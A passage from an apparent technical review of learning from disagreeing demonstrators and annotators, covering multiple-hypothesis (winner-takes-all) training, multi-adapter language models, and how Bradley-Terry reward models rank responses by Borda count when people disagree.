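For a third test, they removed the variation among human demonstrators by collecting new demonstrations of the tool task from a trained flow policy that always took the same action in the same situation. A new flow policy still succeeded more often than regression, 72% against 64%. They conclude that several modes in the demonstrations can't explain the flow policy's whole advantage.

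That seems right, but the advantage fell from 20 percentage points with the human demonstrations (78% against 58%) to 8. Pan and colleagues call this a slight narrowing, though the gap shrank by more than half. Variation in what people did could explain some of the change. Other differences between the datasets could also contribute, since a network's actions may be easier for another network to copy.

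They think flow policies do well because they refine an action repeatedly and are trained with added noise. They built a policy using only these two ideas. It is trained on recorded actions with a little noise added, and it makes a first guess at an action, then refines it once. It always gives the same action for the same observation, yet it performed about as well as flow matching. On the hardest set of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for regression with squared error. Adding noise without the second step was no better than regression, and using the second step without noise was worse. They don't know why the combination works so well.

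There seems to be no direct rebuttal. The closest reply, by Datres and colleagues, partly agrees. They estimated how many modes the demonstrations contain in similar situations and found averages of 1.0 to about 1.2 on five common simulated benchmarks. An average can hide rare but important choices. If 5% of situations had two modes and the rest had one, the average would be only 1.05. *PRISM* (2026) notes that Push-T demonstrations split between left and right near the middle of the block but mostly agree near its corners. *MARS Policy* (2026) therefore proposes a policy that keeps several modes only at ambiguous decision points.

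Datres and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to grasp tissue in one of two ways. The regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded. One of the other policies learned only one of them and succeeded 85% of the time, so the robot had to avoid averaging the two ways but didn't need to learn both.

A robot needs only one action that works, as Pan and colleagues point out, but a model that predicts people's ratings needs to represent raters who disagree. If it predicts a confident 4 for the ten raters, it avoids the average but fails to represent half of them. Evidence that robots can do without several modes therefore doesn't apply to reward models.

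### Several actions for the same situation

A policy can also lose modes it can represent. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) found that on tasks with two modes, an ordinary diffusion policy chose the same one almost every time. Changing how noise is paired with actions during training raised the share of the less common mode by 26 percentage points on average, to almost nine times its previous level, with little effect on task success.

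*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the data. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so demonstrations usually contain only one action for each observation. The policy can memorise that action, as a classifier can memorise one person's label for each comment.

They tested this on an artificial task with four equally likely modes and a fixed total of 1,000 recorded actions. With one action for each of 1,000 observations, the policy learned a single mode per observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly helped to find the others. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, it spread its samples evenly over all four modes. Ten actions for each of 100 observations also worked much better than one action per observation, which makes sense because each mode then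 has only about a 6% chance of being missing from an observation's data.

With 100,000 recorded actions, one action per observation was enough, because the policy could learn from similar observations. So when data are scarce, several labels per input can be more useful than new inputs if the goal is to represent every mode. The result may depend on the long training, which gave the networks plenty of time to memorise the training data.

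Chew Chia and colleagues also tried this on a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. At about a tenth of the time steps, they asked the demonstrator for ten different actions from exactly the same state. The resulting policy matched the demonstrator's range of actions more closely than a policy trained on the same number of ordinary examples did. In search, where a program samples several actions and picks the best, ten samples from this policy worked better than a hundred from the ordinary one.

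Collecting the data took about 30 times as much computing. The demonstrator was a planning program, which can easily respond to the same situation ten times. A person could do the same in a simulator that resets after each attempt, but the ten responses would show the range of one person's choices, not how different people would act.

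## Networks that output several guesses and train the closest

Mixtures and flow models describe a whole distribution. A simpler method is to have the network output a fixed number of complete guesses, such as two ratings for every reply, and train only the guess closest to the observed label.

Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli introduced this idea in 2012 as multiple choice learning. Lee, Prakash and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2016, using a separate network for each guess. Rupprecht and colleagues used one network for all the guesses, with only the last layer differing between them. They also extended the method to numerical targets and worked out where the guesses end up. They compared the two designs on labelling every pixel of a photo. One network with four guesses scored 70.3% for overlap with the correct regions, while four separate networks scored 69.1% and used four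 times as many parameters.

### How the guesses divide up the answers

For each training example, the method has three steps:

1. The network reads the input $x$ and outputs $K$ guesses, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$.
2. An ordinary loss $\ell$ measures how far each guess is from the label $y$.
3. Only the smallest of these losses counts, so only the closest guess receives a gradient.

The resulting loss is

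$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{k}\, \ell\bigl(f_k(x), y\bigr).$$

Researchers call this the winner-takes-all loss and call the guesses hypotheses. Since $\ell$ can be any loss, the method also works when the targets are categories or images.

In the ten-rater example, suppose the network's two guesses start at 1 and 3. If the next rating is a 4, the squared errors are 9 and 1, so only the guess at 3 moves up. A rating of 0 moves only the guess at 1. After enough ratings, the guesses are at 0 and 4, and the average loss is zero, compared with 4 for the best single output.

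At any moment, the guesses divide the possible answers into cells, each containing the answers closer to its guess than to any other. This division is called a Voronoi tessellation. With guesses at 1 and 3, the boundary is at 2. Squared error would pull a single output to the average of all the labels, but here it pulls each guess to the average of the labels in its cell. As the guesses move, the boundary moves too, and some labels may change cells. Rupprecht and colleagues show that in any optimal arrangement, every guess is at the average of its cell. They describe the method as an extension of Lloyd's algorithm, which clusters points by alternately assigning each one to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

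Each guess can be at the average of its cell without the arrangement being the best one. Suppose five people rate a reply 0, one rates it 2 and four rate it 4. Guesses at 0 and 3.6 are at the averages of their cells, and so are guesses at 0.33 and 4. The first pair has an average loss of 0.32 and the second has 0.33, and where the guesses start determines which pair training finds. In both pairs, one guess is at a rating nobody gave, because two guesses can't represent three different ratings.

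The guesses depend on the input, so they can be far apart for one reply and close together for another. Rupprecht and colleagues showed this with simulated video of a car approaching a junction with three exits. A network with one output predicted a blurred picture with a faint car at each exit. A network with three guesses predicted three pictures, one for each exit. Once the car had started to turn, all three guesses showed it leaving by the same exit.

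Rupprecht and colleagues also tested photos that contain several objects. Each time a photo appeared in training, it was labelled with the name of one randomly chosen object, much as if a different annotator had labelled it. On one benchmark, average precision rose from 83.8 to 85.1 with nine guesses but fell to 84.7 with thirteen. They attribute the decline to surplus guesses that named objects not in the photo.

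### Nine raters against one

If nine of the ten raters give 0 and one gives 4, the two guesses still go to 0 and 4, because only those values give a loss of zero. An even split between 0 and 4 would produce the same guesses. If we treated the two guesses as equally likely, we would predict an average rating of 2, although the true average is 0.4. Researchers call this problem overconfidence, because the model gives rare answers too much weight.

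Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning*, add a score $\gamma_k$ for each guess, which predicts the probability that the guess will be the closest. For each training label, the loss on the scores is

$$-\ln \gamma_{\text{closest}} - \sum_{\text{other } k} \ln(1-\gamma_k).$$

If a guess is closest to a share $s$ of the labels, the average loss for its score $\gamma_k$ is $-s\ln\gamma_k-(1-s)\ln(1-\gamma_k)$, which is lowest at $\gamma_k=s$. The scores for the nine-to-one split therefore go to 0.9 and 0.1, and weighting the guesses by them gives the correct average of 0.4.

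This works if the network is trained on one rating at a time. The method also accepts several labels for an input at once. Each label then trains its closest guess, and a guess's score becomes the probability that it is closest to at least one label. If the network were trained on all ten ratings together, both guesses would always be closest to at least one, so both scores would go to 1 and become 50% each after rescaling to add up to 1. This scoring is fine for counting the sources of a sound, but it would not distinguish a guess that matches nine raters from a guess that matches one.

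Letzelter and colleagues tested their networks on estimating the directions of up to three simultaneous sound sources from simulated recordings. The first number in each cell below is the Wasserstein distance between the weighted guesses and the true directions. The second is the average distance from each source to its nearest guess. Both are in degrees, and lower is better.

| Method | One source | Two sources | Three sources |
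|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 4.0 / 4.0 | 24.7 / 24.7 | 39.7 / 39.7 |
| Five guesses, equal weights | 48.2 / 3.6 | 44.4 / 6.5 | 41.8 / 10.4 |
| Five guesses, learned scores | 7.0 / 3.9 | 13.9 / 7.2 | 20.8 / 11.3 |
| One position for each possible source | 6.2 / 3.6 | 14.7 / 10.6 | 23.4 / 18.1 |

With equal weights, one guess was nearly always good, but the others could be anywhere because nothing trained them for that input. The scores corrected most of this. Equal weights are a weak baseline, though, and guesses with scores had a much smaller advantage over a method designed for locating sounds (the last row). When there was only one source, a single guess did better than five guesses with scores.

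The scores estimate how the labels divide among the guesses, but they don't measure how reliable that estimate is for a given input. In a later paper, Letzelter and colleagues say there is no evidence yet that such a network can detect inputs unlike its training data.

### Guesses that never come closest

Suppose the two guesses for the ten raters start at 1 and 10. The boundary between them is then at 5.5, and every rating is closer to the first guess, so only that guess is trained. It moves to 2, the average of all the ratings, which moves the boundary to 6. The second guess is still never trained, and the network learns only the average, a failure researchers call collapse.

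Rupprecht and colleagues avoid it by relaxing the loss. They give the closest guess a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and split the remaining $\varepsilon$, set to 0.05, among the other guesses. They also leave out each guess at random 1% of the time. The guess at 10 now drifts slowly towards the ratings. Once it gets below 6, it is closer to the ratings of 4 than the guess at 2 is, and those ratings then pull it strongly.

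The cost is that every guess also feels a weak pull from labels in the other cells. For the even split, the guesses end up at 0.2 and 3.8 instead of 0 and 4, which hardly matters. For the nine-to-one split, the upper guess gets a weight of 0.95 from one rater and 0.05 from each of the other nine, so it settles at

$$\frac{0.95\times 4 + 9\times 0.05\times 0}{0.95 + 9\times 0.05} \approx 2.7.$$

The guess for the majority hardly moves, at 0.02. A 5% relaxation can therefore seriously distort a small minority's answer, the answer that several guesses are supposed to preserve. The same effect left faint cars at the other exits in the junction pictures.

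Reducing the relaxation during training can avoid the permanent distortion. A 2019 variant updates the $n$ closest guesses and gradually lowers $n$. *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning* (Perera, Letzelter and colleagues, 2024) instead divides each update among the guesses in proportion to $e^{-\ell_k/T}$, where $\ell_k$ is the loss of guess $k$ and $T$ is a temperature that falls over time. With guesses at 1 and 3 and a rating of 4, the farther guess gets 27% of the update at a temperature of 8, but only 0.03% at a temperature of 1. Every guess can therefore move toward some labels early in training, and the method ends up close to ordinary winner-takes-all training.

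It is unclear how often collapse happens in practice. Letzelter and colleagues didn't observe it in their sound experiments, even without a remedy, and think random variation between training batches prevents it. The relaxed loss still combines well with learned scores. With two sources, adding it reduced the Wasserstein distance from 13.9 to 12.1 degrees but raised the distance to the nearest guess from 7.2 to 8.8.

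### Guesses that spread out too far

With many guesses, one might hope to do without scores, because a region with more labels could simply attract more guesses. If 90% of the guesses were near 0, they would show that 90% of people rate the reply near 0. Leemann, Sackmann and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Preserving Multiple Hypotheses Prediction for Uncertainty Modeling*, point out that squared error doesn't produce this result. If the labels have density $p$ and consist of $n$ numbers each, the density of a large number of guesses is proportional to

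$$p^{\,n/(n+2)}.$$

When the target is a single number, the density of guesses is proportional to the cube root of the label density $p$. A region where labels are eight times as dense gets only twice as many guesses per unit of length, so the guesses overrepresent unusual answers. This happens because squared error penalises distant labels heavily. Halving the distance between a label and its nearest guess reduces the squared error by 300 if they start 20 units apart, but by only 3 if they start 2 units apart.

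Leemann and colleagues replace the squared error with the logarithm of the distance, adding a small constant inside the logarithm to keep the loss finite. Halving the distance then reduces the loss by about the same amount wherever the label is, and the guesses follow the density of the labels. They tested this on about 3 million examples of drivers' behaviour. Given a description of the traffic, the network made 100 guesses of a car's next steering angle and acceleration. They fitted a density to the guesses and measured how well it predicted what drivers did. The average negative log-likelihood fell from −0.73 with squared error to −1.33 with the logarithm (lower is better).

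The result behind these networks holds only for continuous distributions, as the number of guesses grows without limit, so it does not apply to ratings on a short scale such as 0 to 4. If nine raters give 0 and one gives 4, one guess at 0 and one at 4 already minimise the loss, and the loss does not determine where the remaining guesses go. Learned scores are the better solution for such ratings.

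### From guesses to a density

Guesses and scores give a probability for each cell but not the distribution of labels inside it. A simple solution is to centre a bell curve of width $h$ on each guess and weight it by the guess's score. But wide curves extend into neighbouring cells. For the nine-to-one split, curves with a width of 2 would put 23% of the probability above a rating of 2, although only 10% of the raters gave ratings that high.

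Letzelter and colleagues therefore cut off each curve at the boundary of its cell and rescale what remains:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k\,\frac{\phi_h\bigl(y-f_k(x)\bigr)}{V_k}\;\mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ is in cell } k\,].$$

Here $\phi_h$ is the bell curve, $V_k$ is the part of its area that lies inside cell $k$, and the last factor is 1 inside the cell and 0 outside. Each cell keeps the probability given by its score, so the 10% stays at 10% for any width. A very small width $h$ gives a spike at each guess, and a very large one spreads the probability evenly within each cell. After training, they choose one width for all the cells, the one that works best on held-out data. They also prove that, for any width, the estimate approaches the true distribution as the number of guesses grows, provided training has found the best guesses and scores.

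The formula closely resembles that of Bishop's mixture density network, with scores in place of weights and guesses in place of means. But training the guesses doesn't involve the widths or the scores, and the components of a mixture overlap, unlike the guesses. A guess with a low score still gets the full gradient whenever it is the closest, whereas a mixture component with almost no weight does not.

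Letzelter and colleagues compared their method with a mixture density network on ten standard regression datasets, using five guesses and scoring by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Their method had the lower average on four datasets and the mixture density network on four others, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. The mixture density network didn't converge on the remaining two. This is a respectable result for a method that doesn't train on the likelihood directly.

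On the dataset of wine quality ratings, the mixture density network did much better, scoring −1.53 against 0.37. But the ratings are whole numbers, so the lead may come from the network shrinking the widths of its components rather than from better predictions.

Multiple guesses have a clearer advantage when the output consists of many numbers. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a mixture density network with five components to locate 14 joints of a person in a photo. In the example they show, it gave one pose 98% of the weight and another 1.9%, and the other three components were useless. They couldn't get a mixture density network to converge when predicting whole video frames, while a network that output multiple guesses trained without difficulty. A mixture density network still seems preferable for outputs of one or two numbers when the probabilities matter more than the individual answers,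 because it learns the weights and widths together.

### Several adapters for a language model

Sampling a language model several times can produce different answers, but they often differ in wording rather than substance. *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling* (2025) trains a language model to produce several distinct answers. Repeating the last layer for each guess would be impractical in a large model, so the method gives each guess its own low-rank adapter. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, whose own parameters stay fixed. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

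For each training text $t$ and its context $c$, every adapter computes the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its words (or parts of words). The adapter with the highest probability gets the update. According to slides by Letzelter, the loss is the average of

$$-\max_{k}\, \ln p(t \mid c;\, \theta_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ are the parameters of adapter $k$, in a relaxed version like the one above.

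Because the winning adapter is chosen for the whole text, it can learn one approach when some people comfort a panicking speaker and others give brisk advice. If a different adapter could win each word, every adapter would learn from a mixture of both.

The loss is close to that of an ordinary mixture of $K$ equally weighted adapters. The mixture gives a text at least $1/K$ of the probability that its best adapter does, so the two losses differ by at most $\ln K$, or about 1.6 nats for an entire text with five adapters. Small advantages add up over the words of a long text, as they do over the dimensions of a Gaussian. One adapter could therefore, by chance, give nearly every text the highest probability early in training, which is a good reason to relax the loss.

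The experiments cover audio captioning with Qwen2-Audio, image captioning with LLaVA, and machine translation with ALMA. Letzelter's slides list two kinds of measure, the quality of the best answer and the diversity of the answers. These suit captioning, where several descriptions can be equally good, but neither the quality measure nor the loss accounts for how often each adapter gives the closest answer. For feedback from people who disagree, the adapters would also need learned scores. Without them, an answer that 10% of people want would look as popular as one that 90% want.

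### Competing explanations and ambiguity labels

Producing several guesses can also help a model decide when not to answer. Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) study this in *CHASE*, using simulated videos of two lipid bubbles that are either separate or connected by a thin neck. The neck is often invisible, so some videos don't contain enough evidence for either answer.

The network has two output heads, one for each explanation. The "connected" head learns to predict the next frame in videos of connected bubbles, and the "disconnected" head learns to do so in videos of separate ones. The label determines which head to train, rather than the smallest loss, so this is not winner-takes-all training. An extra loss term penalizes the network unless the correct head predicts better than the other by a margin. On a new video, the model chooses the explanation whose head has the smaller prediction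 error. If the errors are similar, neither explanation fits much better, and the model can abstain.

A system like this could do well because it compares explanations, or because it was trained on labels that mark which videos are ambiguous. The simulator makes it possible to separate these two effects. Jhawar and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers and competing heads, and combined each with two versions of a selector, a small network that decides when to abstain. One version learned only from the model's errors, and the other also learned from the simulator's ambiguity labels. All four combinations had a target of answering 80% of the videos.

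| Model | Selector learned from | Errors among answers | Ambiguous videos rejected | Abstentions that were on ambiguous videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers | errors | 4.4% | 27.1% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary classifiers | errors and ambiguity | 4.4% | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| Competing heads | errors | 4.0% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| Competing heads | errors and ambiguity | 4.6% | 46.1% | 63.4% |

The ambiguity labels didn't help the ordinary classifiers, whose outputs apparently lacked the information the selector needed. Competing heads helped a little on their own and much more with the labels, so most of the benefit comes from combining the two. The number of errors hardly changed, because the model can still get an ambiguous video right by luck. Judging by the figures, about a quarter of the videos were ambiguous, so even abstaining at random would have scored about 25% in the last column.

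The comparison also included a winner-takes-all network with five guesses, which abstained when its guesses varied. It made errors on 12.8% of the videos it answered, far more than the ordinary classifiers. This is not surprising, because the question has only two possible answers. If one guess is always "connected" and another is always "disconnected", the winner-takes-all loss is small even if the network ignores the video. With the selector trained on ambiguity labels, the same network's error rate fell to 8.5%.

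Here, a case counts as ambiguous when a setting in the simulator exceeds a threshold, which is a much cleaner definition than disagreement among people. The evidence from real bubbles is weak. The model answered 8 of 11 cases, all correctly, and abstained on the only disconnected pair, but always answering "connected" would have been right in 10 of the 11. For human feedback, the share of annotators in the minority could perhaps replace the ambiguity label. The results suggest that such labels would help little unless the model's outputs already distinguish cases where competing answers are about equally plausible from ordinary hard cases.

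### When the labels fit several rules

The ambiguity discussed so far concerns single inputs. A whole dataset can also be ambiguous, because several rules connecting inputs to labels may fit it equally well.

A rule may itself allow more than one answer. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of an app that learns which emojis to offer after a message. The learner sees one message at a time, lists some emojis, and then sees the one the user chose. The list is correct if it contains the chosen emoji and nothing that the true rule excludes. Leaving out the user's choice is an overconfidence mistake, and including an emoji that the rule excludes is an underconfidence mistake. Winner-takes-all training penalises only overconfidence mistakes.

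Underconfidence is hard to correct because the feedback doesn't reveal it. Suppose there are 1,024 types of message, and both a heart and a thumbs-up are appropriate replies to every type except one, for which only a heart is. Nobody tells the learner which type is the exception. If it lists both emojis for that type, the user sends a heart, which is on the list, so no mistake is registered. The learner can find the exception only by listing the heart alone and checking whether a thumbs-up ever appears, which can mean a mistake for each of the other 1,023 types. In the ordinary setting, where each rule allows one answer and the learner gives one, ten mistakes are enough to single out one of 1,024 rules.

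If the number of types is unlimited, a learner makes roughly $\sqrt N$ mistakes over $N$ messages in the worst case. With 10,000 messages, an adversary can show 100 types 100 times each. A learner that always lists both emojis for some type may make 100 invisible mistakes on it, and one that tries the heart alone for every type may make a visible mistake on each of the 100 types. Kosoy proves that for any class of rules, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a constant or grows like $\sqrt N$ or $N$, up to logarithmic factors. The theory applies only if users never choose an emoji the rule excludes, so it doesn't yet cover annotation errors.

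The training data may also fit several rules equally well, even though each rule gives a single answer. Suppose that in every comparison people made, the reply they preferred was both longer and more accurate. A reward model could learn to prefer length or accuracy, and either would fit the data perfectly. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis; Yoonho Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several heads to fit the labelled data but give different predictions on additional unlabelled inputs. These inputs need to include cases where the rules give different answers, such as long, inaccurate replies.

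DivDis measures how much two heads differ by the mutual information between their predictions, which is zero if one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Simply rewarding opposite predictions would be a mistake, because a head that always predicts the opposite of another contains the same information. Another term keeps the fraction of inputs to which each head gives each answer close to an expected fraction. Otherwise a head could be independent of the others by giving the same answer to every unlabelled input. A few new labels then determine which head to use, and the most useful inputs to label are those on which the heads disagree. In the example, one person's choice between a long, inaccurate reply and a short, accurate one could be enough to identify the right head.

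Choosing one head is risky if the new labels contain slips. Yoonho Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, instead weight all the heads by how well they predict a few new examples:

$$w_k \propto e^{-L_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the total loss of head $k$ on those examples. Suppose one head of a reward model gave each of a new user's three choices a probability of 80%, and another head gave each of them 40%. With the logarithmic loss, their weights are in the ratio $0.8^3$ to $0.4^3$, or about 89% to 11%. A fourth choice to which the first head gave 20% and the second 60% would bring the ratio to 73% and 27%, so one surprising answer doesn't discard a head. The network itself needs no further training.

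They report that with five preference pairs from each of 18 test sets, their reward model was more accurate than the previous best model with 2 billion parameters. Part of this gain presumably comes from seeing five examples of what counts as a better answer in each test set. The method is also practical because a new user can supply five choices much more easily than enough data to train a reward model. But reweighting can only help if some head already represents what the user wants, so it can't produce a preference for brisk advice over sympathy if the original data contain no trace of one.

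## What a single reward score learns from people who disagree

When annotators disagree, a standard reward model has to combine their judgments into a single score for each response. The loss function determines how it combines them, so developers rarely choose the rule themselves.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users but much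 worse for those who need the grant to afford college. The hidden context is the user's income, which determines the preference but isn't included in the question and response that the reward model receives.

Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 point of benefit by reading a paragraph about the grant that is irrelevant to them, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant then adds 3.2 points of benefit on average, but the response that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons scores that response 1.39 lower than the one without the grant.

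Let $u(a,z)$ be how good response $a$ is in context $z$. The context can be the person's identity, the date, a passing mood that leads to a careless choice, or the instructions the annotators followed. A person in context $z$ prefers $a$ to $b$ if $u(a,z) > u(b,z)$, so the share of people who prefer $a$ depends on how common each context is. The reward model, however, has to learn a score that depends on $a$ alone.

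Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden instructions with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some comparisons favor the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on both. They gave the models 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of the pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model scored the more helpful response higher 49.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the combined model and 72.6% for the helpfulness model.

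In the original data, the harmlessness comparisons mostly came with harmful requests, so a model could tell from the prompt which standard applied. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the standard is hidden, but a real reward model may be able to infer some of its context from the prompt.

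### Why the score follows the Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts.

The proof compares two totals. Let $s_a$ be the score of response $a$, $\sigma$ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $p(a,c)$ the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. When the loss is at its minimum, every response satisfies

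$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(s_a-s_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if it is compared once with each rival, and the right side is the average number it gets from people. If the two differed, changing $s_a$ would lower the loss. If $a$ has a higher score than $b$, the model predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against every other rival and wins more than half of the comparisons between the two. So $a$ has a higher predicted total than $b$ and, because the two sides are equal, a higher actual total.

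The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses compared equally often. It also assumes that the model can give each response any score, whereas a network tends to give similar scores to similar texts. (A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite if one response always wins, and doesn't change the order.) Real datasets usually contain only a few responses to each prompt, so the theorem describes the goal of training rather than its exact result.

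In a small simulation, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely. Options had values from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its value in every context. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was twice its value in half of the contexts and zero in the other half. Average utility is highest for the option at 1, but that option has a Borda count of 55%, compared with 89% for an option at 0.79. Training therefore favours the safe option just below the threshold.

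*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews learned voting rules and auctions. It points out that many machine learning systems implement such rules without anyone examining whether the rules are desirable.

### Incentives to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonest voting. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer brisk advice to sympathy, the other 40 prefer sympathy, and all of them like an off-topic joke least. Brisk advice wins 60% of its comparisons with sympathy and 100% of those with the joke, so its Borda count is 80%, while sympathy's is 70%. If the 40 who prefer sympathy falsely claim to prefer the joke to brisk advice, the count for brisk advice drops to 60%, and the reward model ranks sympathy first.

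Siththaranjan and colleagues present no evidence that annotators do this, and a paid annotator who will never use the chatbot has little reason to. Users have more reason to if they know their feedback trains a product they depend on. Averaging ratings wouldn't remove the incentive, because someone who thinks a reply deserves a 3 can lower its average further by giving it a 0.

### Averages from ratings, win rates from comparisons

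If people could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, regression with squared error would learn the average utility of each response, for the reason given earlier. In the Pell Grant example, it would favour mentioning the grant. Real ratings are much less reliable. For example, one annotator rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100.

Training on comparisons can rank a response with a lower average first, even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Response A is worth 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B is worth 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and C is worth 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Training ranks B first because its frequent wins over C give it a Borda count (average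 win rate against the other two) of 65%, compared with 60% for A.

The Borda count is also the response's average percentile across people's individual rankings. It therefore depends on how many alternatives each person likes less, but not on how much less they like them. In the Pell Grant example, missing out on college counts no more than mild annoyance if both move a response by the same number of places.

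Annotators may choose less consistently between responses they value almost equally, but once they nearly always pick the same one, a stronger preference barely changes the comparison data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer response A to response B (1 against 0.5) and 10% find A offensive (−10 against 0.5). If each group follows the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 56% of the comparisons, although its average value across all the people is lower than B's. A would still win 56% if the offended group valued it at −1,000.

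An average would count that −1,000 in full, so a tenth of the population would decide the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Giving those people less weight, as the Borda count does, is therefore sometimes an advantage.

In general, no training method can recover the average value people place on a response from anonymous comparisons. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of the population and −1 to the other half. B's average is 1, so it is better than A on average. If B were instead worth 1 and −3, its average would be −1, making it worse. People would split 50–50 in both cases, so a developer could not tell the cases apart even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for people whose choices are noisy and depend on how strongly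 they feel. To do better, a developer needs some information about which annotator made which choice.

### When no set of scores fits

A Bradley-Terry model can describe each group in a population and still fail to describe the whole population. Shirali and colleagues use an example in which two equally large groups value three responses as follows:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
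| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If each group follows the Bradley-Terry formula, Y beats X in 50.2% of comparisons and Z in 52.0%. To match these figures, a single model must score Y about 0.01 above X and 0.08 above Z. X is then about 0.07 above Z, which predicts that X beats Z in 51.8% of comparisons. But people prefer X to Z in 57.5% of comparisons, so no three scores fit all three results.

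Training compromises between pairs, giving more weight to those that occur more often. If Z makes up 2% of the responses in the data, and X and Y share the rest equally, training ranks Y first. If Z makes up 4%, training ranks X first, because X does better against Z than Y does. The order depends on Z's share even with unlimited data. The ranking follows a Borda count in which each rival is weighted by how often it appears. If everyone shared the same scores, the better response would have better odds against every rival, so the mix of rivals could not reverse the order.

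The ranking also depends on how consistently people choose. When all three responses are equally common, training ranks X first. If the same people chose less consistently, as if every gap in the table were half as large, training would rank Y first. Neither change affects the averages.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, argue that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error on a mixed population, however flexible the network. They compare its loss with that of a predictor that knows each annotator's group. Suppose there are $K$ groups, each making up at least a share $\rho$ of the annotators, and group $k$ prefers the first response of a pair with probability $p_k$. On that pair, the single model's average loss is higher by at least

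$$2\rho K\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_K).$$

Their theorem as stated averages each group's probabilities over all pairs before taking the variance. If both responses are independent samples from the same chatbot, every group prefers the first one 50% of the time on average, so the variance is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any extra error. But the same proof works for one pair at a time and gives the formula above.

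For two equal groups that prefer the first response with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the formula gives an extra loss of at least 0.32, and the actual figure is 0.37. The best prediction for an annotator from an unknown group is 50%, which a Bradley-Terry model makes by giving both responses the same score. Any other predictor that doesn't know the group has the same minimum loss, including a mixture of reward models that sees only the prompt. The extra loss is therefore not a fault of the Bradley-Terry formula, and it measures how much a model could gain from knowing the annotator's group. The failure to fit X, Y and Z is a separate problem, which a more flexible model of the population's choices could avoid without knowing anyone's group.

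### Medium-length summaries

Shirali and colleagues also give an example in which the pooled ranking favours a compromise. Three equally large groups rate summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average. But when people choose between a medium and a short one, groups 1 and 3 mildly prefer the medium one and choose it 73% of the time. Group 2 strongly prefers the short one and chooses it 95% of the time, but even the strongest preference couldn't raise that above 100%. Overall, the medium summary wins 50.3% of the comparisons. By symmetry, it also beats the long one 50.3% of the time, so a model trained on comparisons ranks medium first. A majority vote on each pair would also choose medium, so replacing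 the Borda count with another common voting rule might not help.

Medium summaries have a learned score about 0.01 above the other lengths, although their average reward is 0.33 lower. Even with about 25,000 comparisons between medium summaries and another length, the standard error of the win rate would be as large as medium's lead in win rate. A smaller dataset could therefore easily produce a different ranking, but it would be unlikely to show that medium is clearly worse on average.

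### Rankings from survey answers

To see whether such reversals occur with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used US surveys by the Pew Research Center. For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four answers that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers grouped respondents by political leaning and used the share of each group that chose an answer to estimate how the group valued it.

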